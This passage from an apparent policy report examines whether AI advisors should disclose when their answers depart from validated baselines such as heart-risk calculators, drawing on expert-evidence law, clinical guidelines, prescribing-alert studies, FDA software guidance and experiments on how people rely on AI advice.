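Later judges filled this gap, according to *Legal obligations* by the Forensic Science Regulator, who oversees the quality of forensic work in England and Wales. In a 1995 case about child abuse, Mr Justice Wall held that an expert who advances a controversial hypothesis has "a very heavy duty" to tell the court that it is controversial and to supply all the material that contradicts it. In 2005, the Court of Appeal applied both judges' guidance to criminal trials. A year later, in *R v Bowman*, it added that where opinions differ, the expert's report must summarize the range of opinion and give reasons for the expert's own view.

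Practice Direction 35, which the Ministry of Justice last updated in October 2023, contains the same requirement for civil cases. Experts must also state any qualification to their opinion and make clear when they can't reach a definite one. To comply, the cardiologist might explain the departure from QRISK3 by writing that the calculator gives 6%, that many doctors would accept this figure, and that 15% is more realistic because the patient has an inherited disorder the calculator leaves out.

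It is less clear that the rule covers every baseline, because it refers to a range of opinion and a formula's output isn't an opinion. QRISK3 probably counts, since NICE recommends it and many doctors therefore rely on it. But an accurate tool that few experts use might not, even though the court would learn more from its answer than from another expert's guess.

### Criminal cases in England and Wales

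The Criminal Procedure Rules require the same summary of the range of opinion. In criminal cases, the judge must also decide whether an expert's opinion is reliable enough to admit, and the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2024) list factors the judge may consider. One is where the opinion lies in the range and whether the expert has properly explained preferring it. Another is whether the expert followed established practice and, if not, has properly explained why. These factors do not directly require the expert to do anything, but an expert who ignores them risks having the evidence excluded.

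Even a proper explanation gives little protection against a bad departure, as the federal officers' written justifications for overriding the PCRA showed. A judge can tell whether a reason is coherent and relevant to the case, but will find it much harder to judge whether experts who act on such reasons predict better than those who don't.

Since November 18, 2025, the *Fourth Amendment to the Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2025) has required experts who did not comply with their profession's code of practice to explain why. They must also either describe how they reduced any material risk to the reliability of their opinion or explain why they think there was none. Experts already had to declare that they had complied with the code, list any exceptions and detail what they had done to reduce the risk of error. Those whose reports fall under the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory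 code make a separate declaration. In December 2025, the government's page on the *Criminal Procedure Rules 2025 and Criminal Practice Directions 2023* still listed this amendment as the latest.

This declaration is a better model for AI advisors than the duty to summarize the range of opinion, because the expert must address whether the departure made the answer less reliable. But it applies only to breaches of a professional code, so an expert who adjusts a risk score without breaching one need not make the declaration.

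### The expert's own record

The same directions require experts to disclose facts about their past performance, including criticism from a judge, any appeal that succeeded because their evidence was deficient, and a history of poor results in proficiency tests. The 2025 amendment added any material advice or warning from a professional or regulatory body, and made clear that experts must disclose past adverse findings even if they have since fixed the problem.

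This resembles a track-record statement, but it concerns the individual expert. The cardiologist would have to disclose having failed a proficiency test, but someone with a clean record would not have to add that experts in general tend to lose accuracy when they override a tool. If a professional body had warned its members against adjusting a particular score, an expert who adjusted it would probably have to disclose the warning, but would not have to disclose a published study with the same message.

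However, the Crown Prosecution Service explains in its guidance that experts have a broader duty to tell the side that instructed them about anything that might undermine their opinion. A defense lawyer could reasonably argue that this covers the poor record of overrides in offender risk assessment, but a prosecution expert could answer that other people's overrides are weak evidence about their own. The examples listed in the guidance don't settle the matter, because they all concern the expert or the expert's employer, their methods or their standards, and not the average accuracy of departures from established methods.

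The duty is also limited to what the expert knows. A footnote to the directions explains that the rules don't require "persistent or disproportionate enquiry", so an expert who has never read the research on overrides has nothing to disclose about it.

### Error rates in American courts

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Rulemakers amended the rule in 2023 to spell out this burden because many courts had been admitting doubtful testimony and leaving the jury to decide how much weight to give it.

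Courts judge whether a method is reliable using factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. They can consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its known error rate is, whether there are standards for using it, and how widely the field accepts it. No single factor is decisive, so a court can admit testimony based on a method with an unknown error rate.

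The error rate is the track record of a method, and an expert who departs from the tool is using a different method. Suppose a probation officer testifies that researchers have tested the PCRA on hundreds of thousands of people, then reports a category the officer chose in place of the tool's. Those tests support the category the officer rejected. The court needs the error rate of officers who override the PCRA. A lawyer can raise this under Rule 702, because its last requirement concerns how the expert applied the method. But the rule only helps the judge decide whether to admit the testimony, and it doesn't require the officer to tell the jury how overrides usually turn out.

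Ten years before *Daubert*, the Supreme Court considered expert predictions with a poor track record in *Barefoot v. Estelle*. A Texas jury had to decide whether Thomas Barefoot, who had killed a police officer, would be dangerous in the future. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him testified that he would be, and one put the chance at 100%. The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of dangerousness were wrong in about two cases out of three. The Court still allowed the testimony, and Barefoot was executed in 1984. Its main reason was that the defense could cross-examine the psychiatrists and call its own experts.

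The decision shows how much the legal system relies on the opposing side to expose an expert's bad record. The Court accepted that jurors might need to hear about the errors, but left it to the defense, rather than the psychiatrists, to tell them.

### The stalled rule on evidence from AI

Rule 702 covers an expert who uses an AI system, but it may not cover AI output that reaches the court without an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) quotes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example that no federal or state rule of evidence squarely bars a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. The federal committee on evidence rules tried to close this gap with a proposed Rule 707, released for public comment in August 2025. Under the proposal, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the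 standards of Rule 702 if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person.

The committee decided on May 7, 2026 not to advance the rule for now. Its chair described the comments as mixed in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad a term. A few thought there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the New York City Bar Association and the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always have to vouch for the system.

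The committee's redraft covers only artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. Under a draft note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether it keeps records that would let someone reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the evidence, though validation studies could justify admitting it.

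Because a lawyer can't cross-examine an AI system, the note also suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a general warning for the listener. But it applies equally to an AI system that reports QRISK3's answer and one that replaces it with a guess, so it would not help jurors tell them apart.

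The redraft would need a new round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to discuss whether the rule was needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents companies and defense lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The states have not agreed on a solution either, according to Bellin.

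### Forensic psychologists and adjusted risk scores

In court cases, forensic psychologists often have to decide whether to depart from a validated score. The American Psychological Association's *Specialty Guidelines for Forensic Psychology* encourage them to base their opinions on adequate science and on reliable methods properly applied to the case. If they rely on a new method, they should disclose its status and limitations. If a test has not been validated for the setting where they use it, they should describe its strengths and weaknesses and explain how they extrapolated from its results to the case. The guidelines are aspirational, so a psychologist who doesn't follow them has not necessarily broken a professional rule. The association has extended them only until December 31, 2026.

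An evaluator who raised someone's risk score on a hunch would be using an untested method, so a careful reading of the guidelines supports disclosing the method's limits. But the guidelines don't specifically address overrides, and an evaluator could easily see the adjustment as ordinary professional judgment.

Static-99 is a ten-item tool that estimates a man's risk of committing another sexual offense from facts such as his age and criminal record. Courts have used it and its successor, Static-99R, to help decide whether to detain men after their prison sentences end. Static-99's developers advise against adjusting the score, but evaluators can discuss other risk factors separately. Readers can then see the baseline estimate apart from anything the evaluator added.

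The tool's 2003 coding manual also includes sample wording for reports. In it, the evaluator gives the score, the risk category and the reoffending rates of men with similar scores. The evaluator then explains that these rates describe groups, and that the risk of the man being assessed may be higher or lower because of factors the tool does not measure.

That caveat is true, but it could make a departure seem better founded than it is. A judge who reads that the real risk may be higher, and then reads an evaluator's reasons for thinking so, may conclude that the evaluator has corrected the tool. The sample wording does not include a warning that such corrections tend to reduce accuracy. The developers know about this problem and advise evaluators accordingly, but the warning may not reach the person who reads the report.

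### Whether experts comply

Most of the evidence on compliance is complaints from judges. *Legal obligations* quotes a 2014 immigration tribunal that said judicial condemnation of experts who don't understand their responsibilities was "far from uncommon". The tribunal cited an earlier case in which Lord Woolf found that an expert had "no conception of the requirements". Only a year after setting out experts' duties in detail, the Court of Appeal issued its guidance in *Bowman* because of how experts had prepared their reports for that appeal. In 2019 the Lord Chief Justice had to remind defense lawyers that they were responsible for making sure their experts understood the rules.

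These examples can't show how often experts break the rules, since judges have little reason to comment on a report that complies. Many violations may also go unnoticed. If an expert ignores a calculator that the other side doesn't know about, nobody will point out the omission to the judge. A researcher could compare a random sample of expert reports with the relevant tools and count the undisclosed departures, but the rules don't provide for such a check.

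Some senior judges think the rules have helped. Lord Hughes told a parliamentary committee that English courts had made considerable progress against partisan experts over 20 to 25 years. He contrasted this with the United States, where experts have no general duty to the court and some, he said, market themselves as more positive than their rivals. His comparison is an informed opinion, not a measurement. But the incentive he describes matters for AI advisors too, because a company may find that users prefer a confident answer to one with many caveats.

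### What an AI advisor's user lacks

In court, the other side can learn about the 6% by hiring a second cardiologist who runs QRISK3. Under Practice Direction 35, the judge can order the two experts to meet and write a joint statement of where they disagree and why, or have them testify together and question each other. A lawyer can ask the first cardiologist how often doctors are right when they override the calculator. An expert who signs a false statement without honestly believing it can face proceedings for contempt of court. One who was careless can expect the judge to criticize them publicly, and will have to disclose that criticism in later criminal cases.

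A user who asks a chatbot about their heart has none of these protections. They could ask a second chatbot or a doctor, but they would first need a reason to doubt the answer. Courts can do without a rule requiring a track-record statement because someone else has the opportunity and motive to raise the subject. If an AI advisor doesn't mention its record, probably nobody will, so the lack of a court rule doesn't mean that AI advisors shouldn't give such a statement.

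There is a case for requiring less disclosure from an AI advisor, though. An expert's report can run to dozens of pages, and judges and lawyers are paid to read it. A chatbot's user may want three sentences, and a full range of opinion on every health question would make the answer hard to find. Most conversations also matter less than a trial. These are good reasons to keep disclosures short and limit them to material departures, but they don't justify hiding a difference between 6% and 15%.

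An expert's duty to disclose covers only what the expert knows, and this limit is harder to apply to AI advisors. A cardiologist who rejects QRISK3's answer normally knows they are doing so, but an AI advisor may never have consulted the calculator. The limit could also discourage testing, because a developer would have to disclose an embarrassing result, such as a departure slope near zero, only if it had measured the slope.

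The English directions partly address this problem by requiring human experts to disclose the lack of any accreditation that the court might expect them to have, so an expert who avoids assessment may still have something to declare. A similar rule could require an AI developer to disclose that nobody has tested its advisor's departures from QRISK3. The developer could also run such a test more easily than a cardiologist could. One cardiologist may give evidence about a few dozen patients in a career and never learn what happened to most of them, while a developer can run the same advisor on thousands of old medical records with known outcomes.

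## What clinical guidelines and medical software require

Unlike courts, which deal with a departure after an expert has made it, medical guidelines can provide for departures in advance by listing facts that a calculator leaves out and explaining how a doctor should take them into account. The American cholesterol guideline of March 2026 does this in three steps: calculate, personalize and reclassify.

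### Adjustments that a guideline allows

Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* summarizes the steps. The doctor first uses the PREVENT calculator to estimate the patient's 10-year risk, which can be low (under 3%), borderline (3% to just under 5%), intermediate (5% to just under 10%) or high. For people aged 30 to 59, the doctor can also calculate a 30-year risk. If the 30-year risk is 10% or more, a statin can be reasonable even when the 10-year risk is low.

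The doctor then personalizes the result by considering "risk enhancers" that PREVENT doesn't include. The American College of Cardiology's *Lower Sooner* (2026) gives examples such as a family history of early heart disease, chronic inflammatory disease and a high level of lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. If the decision is still uncertain, a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries can move the patient to a different category. According to EBSCO, which publishes medical reference works, doctors may defer a statin after some scan results.

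Suppose PREVENT gives the user in the heart case a risk of 4%, and the user's father had a heart attack at 50. The doctor can count the father's heart attack as a reason for treatment, because PREVENT doesn't include family history. With QRISK3, which does include it, the doctor would be counting it twice. Whether a reason justifies departing from the estimate therefore depends on the calculator, so an advisor that mentions the father's heart attack should also name the calculator it used.

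The doctor doesn't have to change the 4%. Khan and Eaton describe the enhancers as possible reasons for earlier or more intensive treatment, and they don't say how many points each one adds. The doctor can tell the patient that the calculator gives 4%, that it leaves out the father's heart attack, which makes a statin worth considering, and that a scan could help settle the question. A patient who hears only "15%" doesn't know where the estimate started, what raised it or what evidence would lower it again.

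A doctor who follows all three steps may reach a different decision from the one the calculator alone would suggest and still be following the guideline. This procedure prevents the double-counting that was common among federal probation officers, but it doesn't ensure that the doctor gives the father's heart attack the right weight. Only the scan tests the doctor's suspicion against a new measurement.

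### What doctors must record and tell the patient

Doctors may also depart from the guideline itself. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, a paper about medical AI, explain that under American law, following a guideline can help a doctor defend against a malpractice claim, but departing from one is not malpractice in itself. They also cite large studies in which only about 55% to 60% of care agreed with guidelines. Some of the departures were probably due to ignorance or old habits. Still, a rule requiring a long explanation for every departure would apply to around two in five decisions.

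British law concentrates on what the patient would want to know. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. A treatment that NICE recommends will usually be a reasonable alternative, so a doctor who advises something else will usually have to mention it, although the judgment doesn't create a special duty for guidelines.

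The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has a more specific rule for prescribing a drug outside the terms of its license. When such use isn't common practice, doctors must record their reasons and should explain to the patient that it isn't routine. This is close to a duty to disclose material departures, though the departure is from a license rather than a guideline. The rule doesn't require doctors to say how often such prescriptions turn out well.

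The standards for patient decision aids, the leaflets and programs that help people choose between treatments, are more exact about numbers. Under the voluntary International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS), an aid should give the rate of each outcome and specify the group of patients that rate applies to. It should use the same time period and denominator when it compares options, present the probabilities in more than one way (in numbers and a diagram, for example), and convey how uncertain they are.

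An aid could follow the rules on format and still mislead the user if it started from the wrong risk. Suppose a statin prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes. Treating 100 people for ten years would then prevent one or two events if their risk is 6%, and nearly four if it is 15%. An advisor that replaces the calculator's 6% with 15% therefore makes the drug look two and a half times as useful. The requirement to specify the group protects best against this, because QRISK3's 6% describes people with certain recorded characteristics, while the advisor's 15% may not describe any group that anyone has followed.

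### Alerts that ask for a reason

Much of the evidence on compulsory explanations comes from prescribing software. When a doctor orders a drug that could interact with another, an alert appears, which the doctor can override or heed by cancelling the order. Many systems prompt for a reason when the doctor overrides. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and found that doctors overrode 79.8% of the alerts. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90% across studies, so there is no typical figure.

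Doctors are right to override many alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million alerts from two Saudi hospitals, where doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Four in five alerts warned of a duplicate drug. A doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to reach a 9 mg dose of warfarin could set off several of these warnings.

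Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 79.5% appropriate. Rare types of alert made up much of this sample, and weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the figure to about 87%. But for alerts about a newly recorded allergy, they judged only 16 of 37 overrides appropriate. Most of the alerts came from crude rules rather than validated predictions, so these results don't show that doctors would do well to override QRISK3.

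The reasons doctors recorded were nearly useless. In 37.7% of overrides they selected no reason, and in another 43.4% they selected "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. They typed something in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

A more sensible reason can also be misleading. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals, where the software had already removed many pointless alerts. They sampled 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. In 121 of the appropriate cases the clinician had promised to monitor the patient, but the records showed monitoring in only 43. Clinicians who gave no reason often seemed to have had one. In another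 80 cases the clinician chose "other" and typed nothing, but the reviewers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of them.

Clinicians elsewhere also often justify an override by promising to do something later. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of blood pressure alerts for patients with kidney disease, clinicians overrode the alert 59.6% of the time. They most often gave as their reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. All of these may be sensible, but the entry doesn't show whether the clinician followed through.

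Some hospitals have tried to get better explanations by showing them to colleagues. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* examined 560 such explanations from clinicians in Chicago who were ordering opioids, risky drug combinations or doubtful tests. The explanations averaged 29 characters, and some were a single word, such as "anxiety" or "discussed". Three physicians rated the appropriateness of 65% of the explanations as uncertain. Many of the decisions may have been sound, because the raters saw only the explanation, not the rest of the record, but a patient or colleague who reads only the explanation has the same difficulty judging the decision.

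### Whether having to explain changes the decision

A compulsory explanation could still be worthwhile if it made doctors reconsider. According to the Chicago paper, such alerts reduced inappropriate antibiotic prescribing in earlier research. The results for opioids are less clear. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, randomly assigned 48 practices to different ways of discouraging opioid prescriptions for new, short-term pain. Requiring a written justification reduced the odds of a prescription by an estimated 26%, but the confidence interval ran from a 54% reduction to an 18% increase. Doctors in the trial prescribed opioids to only 3.1% of patients, which left little room for improvement.

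The same trial tested monthly emails that compared each clinician's prescribing with that of others. The odds of a prescription were 40% lower in practices assigned to the emails, a statistically significant difference. But they were already 40% lower before the emails began, so the practices probably differed for some other reason. This result is therefore not evidence that showing people their track record improves their decisions.

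*Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger effect. The trial tried to reduce, among other things, blood tests for prostate cancer in men aged 76 and over. Before the trial, clinics ordered about 25 of these tests a year per 100 patients. Over 18 months, alerts reduced the rate by 8.7 compared with education alone. The alert, quoted in HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests*, began "You are ordering a test that no guideline recommends". It also described the harms of testing and warned that the record would show an unnecessary test if the doctor went ahead without a justification.

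Because the alert combined these elements, we can't tell from the trial how much the demand for a justification contributed. The statement that the order departed from every guideline may have mattered more. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* reports that testing increased again in the year after the alerts stopped, so doctors seem to have needed the reminder each time. One harm of the alerts was that very high blood sugar became slightly more common among patients whose doctors had been treating their diabetes too aggressively.

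An AI advisor would never type "CCCC" to meet such a requirement, because it can easily produce a fluent and specific justification for almost any answer. Users would therefore lose the clue that a meaningless entry gives them, and there would be no embarrassment of the kind that may make a doctor reconsider. Requiring a reason is more useful if someone can check it. Someone can check "PREVENT does not include your father's heart attack", but not "my overall assessment of your health suggests a higher risk".

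### What the FDA expects of medical software

In the United States, software that helps to make medical decisions can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency first revised on January 6 and reissued on January 29, explains which software is exempt. It interprets four criteria from a 2016 law, and exempt software must meet all of them:

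1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart-rhythm recording.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records, published studies or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

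To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language who the software is for, what information it needs and how it reaches its recommendations. They should also describe the data behind the software and the results of validation studies, so that a doctor can judge whether these apply to the patient. The output should identify missing or unexpected data. If the software relies on a guideline, the doctor should be able to see which version. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion partly because the doctor can't see which facts most influenced the suggestion.

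The FDA is lenient toward heart-risk calculators for doctors. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion for exclusion from the device rules. The 2026 guidance doesn't say that such software now passes, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce those rules against some of it, including a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the tool if it predicted events in the next 24 hours.

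None of the four criteria requires software to report that its answer departs from a guideline or a validated calculator. A developer could fully describe its model, data and validation studies, and its software could still tell a doctor that a patient's risk is 15% without mentioning that PREVENT gives 6%. The guidance is about the basis for the software's own answer, and a competing answer isn't part of that basis, though one could argue that a doctor can't properly review the 15% without knowing about the 6%. The guidance is also nonbinding, so even the disclosures it recommends are not strict duties.

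The omission matters more for patients than for doctors, who can run PREVENT themselves. The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so its fourth criterion doesn't help patients, who are the least able to notice an undisclosed departure from the baseline. According to the FDA, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device and remains subject to the agency's older policies. The law firm Covington noted that the January 6 version contained no new policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers. The reissued text also leaves consumer tools under the older policies and doesn't specify what a patient should be able to review.

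### When the guideline is wrong or out of date

Kaul and Khurshid give good reason to doubt that AI advisors should treat guidelines as the standard answer. Committees take years to write guidelines and seldom update them. The recommendations also have to be simple enough to use, so they can't cover every unusual combination of problems. They rarely say what to do for patients who don't take all their pills, even though a simpler treatment may be better for these patients than one that works only in theory. If advisors had to justify every departure from guidelines, developers might train them to follow guidelines even when a good doctor would not.

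Kaul and Khurshid's main example is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, swollen legs and low potassium who often failed to take her medicines. One of them, diltiazem, was causing the swelling. Another, furosemide, was prescribed to reduce the swelling by removing fluid, but it also lowered her potassium. Doctors call this a prescribing cascade, because one drug treats the side effects of another. Her doctor replaced diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and simplified the schedule, and the treatment succeeded. When Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors, its "guideline-directed" plan increased the furosemide and added two more drugs. Two versions of ChatGPT for medical use also missed the cascade, though they did notice that she often missed her medicines.

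This is one published case, chosen to make a point, and nobody tried OpenEvidence's plan on the patient. The guideline may also not be the only reason for OpenEvidence's mistake. The 2022 American heart failure guideline advises against diltiazem for patients whose hearts pump as weakly as hers did, so replacing it was consistent with the guideline. OpenEvidence went wrong at least partly because it failed to work out why her legs were swollen. Still, the general objection is sound, because scoring advisors only on whether they followed guidelines could penalize an answer that was better for the patient.

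But when a guideline is outdated, an advisor has reason both to depart from it and to say so. An advisor that recognized the cascade could have told the doctor that swelling in heart failure often leads to a higher dose of furosemide, but that diltiazem might be the cause here and a lower dose might be better. The doctor could then have checked the medication history. The explanation would also have helped the doctor catch the error if the advisor had been wrong about the cause. If the advisor had recommended the lower dose without comment, the doctor might have taken it for a mistake and raised the dose anyway.

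Kaul and Khurshid's second example supports disclosure even more directly. For a patient at the Mayo Clinic, OpenEvidence relied on guidelines from 2018 and used a more widely available measure instead of precise laboratory results. It didn't mention that those results might be interpreted differently under newer guidelines and in other sources. The doctor would have seen a guideline cited and had no reason to suspect that a newer one might differ.

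An advisor should therefore name the version of the guideline it uses, even when its answer appears to follow the guideline. Epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) estimates that a 3% risk on PREVENT is roughly equivalent to 7.5% on the calculator it replaced. An advisor that applied the old 7.5% threshold to a PREVENT score of 6% would find no reason to discuss a statin and would unknowingly depart from the current guideline, which recommends one.

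A guideline's age is a better objection to the track-record statement. If researchers measured the accuracy of departures when the guideline was new, their result may not hold after better evidence appears. But if the advisor states only that its advice differs from the 2018 guideline, and why, that statement remains true whichever answer is better.

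## How people respond when told of a departure

Accurately disclosing a departure can still leave the user no better off. If the advisor in the heart case says that its 15% differs from the calculator's 6%, the user may distrust both numbers or accept the 15% anyway. Disclosure helps only if it leads people to rely more on good advice and less on bad advice. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, and it is harder to achieve than a fall in trust.

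### What counts as an improvement

In most of these experiments, people answer a question alone, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. Researchers count how often people adopt the AI's answer when it is better than their own and how often they resist it when it isn't. A disclosure that only makes people more suspicious lowers the first rate and raises the second, while one that improves their judgment raises at least one without lowering the other.

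Suppose an advisor departs from a calculator for 100 users and is more accurate than the calculator for 30 of them. If users accept 60% of departures, whether good or bad, 46 end up with the better answer (18 accept a good departure and 28 reject a bad one). A warning that lowers acceptance of both kinds to 40% raises that number to 54. But if the advisor is more accurate for 70 of the 100, the same warning lowers the number from 54 to 46. Making users more suspicious of all departures therefore helps when most departures are bad, as they were among probation officers and bail judges, and does harm when most are good. Users who can tell good departures from bad ones do better in both situations.

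An intervention can look better than it is if it only makes people follow a mostly accurate AI more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether people use an AI's advice better when they also see separate advice based on each type of data, an explanation in words, or both. With both, people relied on the AI appropriately in 66.9% of cases, compared with 61.8% when they saw only its overall advice. But they were no better at spotting wrong advice. The figure rose because they followed the AI more often, and the AI was right 75% of the time.

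### Warnings about AI in general

Users most often see a one-line warning that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered experiment published in November, tested whether more detailed warnings work better for health questions. Of the 500 American participants, 116 saw only the usual line. The other 384 read a series of cards about particular risks, each with an example of a bad answer. Some cards were specific to health, and some participants also read how language models produce such errors. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

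The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect (0.45 standard deviations). Cards about health lowered it more than general ones. Participants who read the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use AI than those who saw only the usual line (3.85 compared with 3.97, not a statistically significant difference). Participants who knew more about AI did become more confident after reading the cards, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis that measured their knowledge with two questions.

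People can be confident in their judgment without judging well, and their confidence was already high at 3.97 out of 5. A small fall might be healthy if people had overestimated themselves. The experiment did not ask participants to accept or reject an answer that was right or wrong, so it can't show whether their reliance became more appropriate. Ratings also don't always match behavior. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated AI advisors as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their donations did not depend on whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody.

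Studies that did measure behavior give little support to general warnings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026), a review, concludes that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it examined. In one study it cites, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI system tends to fail were more promising, and helped people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three domains.

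A disclosed departure is more like these descriptions than like a general warning, because it concerns one answer and gives the user something to check. But Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being skeptical of an answer, checking it and changing one's decision, and people can do any of these without the others. For example, a user who is told about the 6% may feel uneasy but never run the calculator.

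### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

In one of the studies in that review, *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three measures by randomly assigning 400 people to four versions of advice from GPT-4o. A control group saw the plain advice. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer telling them to verify the information because the AI might not know their full situation. A third saw the words the model was less sure of highlighted in red or pink. The fourth saw the reasoning but had to work out the answer it implied.

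Each person answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. The researchers deliberately mixed good and bad advice. The table shows how often people followed advice that would have improved their answer and how often they resisted advice that would not have. For the jars, any movement toward the AI's estimate counts as following the advice.

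| Version of the advice | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: resisted bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and implied answers made people better at resisting bad advice, but people also seemed to follow good advice less often, though that drop was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer improved both rates. People were 1.17 times as likely to follow good advice as bad when the advice was plain, and 1.62 times as likely when it came with the disclaimer. This difference was significant (p = 0.04), but it was the only significant improvement in this ratio among the study's many comparisons, and it didn't appear in the jar task. The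 disclaimer also didn't significantly improve people's final answers on either task.

The disclaimer was identical under every answer, so it couldn't have helped anyone identify which answers were wrong. If its benefit was real, it probably came from prompting people to reconsider. That benefit may fade as people get used to the message, as doctors do with hospital alerts. Bo and colleagues raise this concern. They also found that on the logic questions, people gained more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one. Asking users how sure they feel is therefore a poor way to test whether a disclosure works.

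### Citations and reasons

An advisor that departs from a calculator will usually give a reason and may cite a source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied how sources affect doctors' decisions. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions. They then saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines or a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

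When the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor adopted the AI's answer in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) if at least one passage seemed to support it, and in 17 of 50 (34.0%) if none did. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor resisted the AI's answer in 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) if at least one passage seemed to support it, and in 23 of 25 (92.0%) if none did. Apparent support therefore made doctors more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

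The second comparison depends on only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't randomly assign supportive passages, so the link may partly reflect doctors judging sources more generously when they already found the answer convincing. In the 219 cases where exactly one side was right at first, the AI was right in 171, but the doctors ended up with the right answer in only 141. Their most common mistake was failing to adopt correct advice, which happened 61 times. They deferred too much, giving up a correct answer, 17 times.

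A source can be accurate without justifying the departure. An advisor that double-counts the father's heart attack can cite good research showing that family history matters. A user who checked the citation would see that it supports this claim and might then accept the double-counting.

Reasons don't always persuade people. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 people chose pension investments. Adding a rationale to the AI's recommendation had no statistically significant effect on how closely they followed it. The review by Blanchard and colleagues reports research in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

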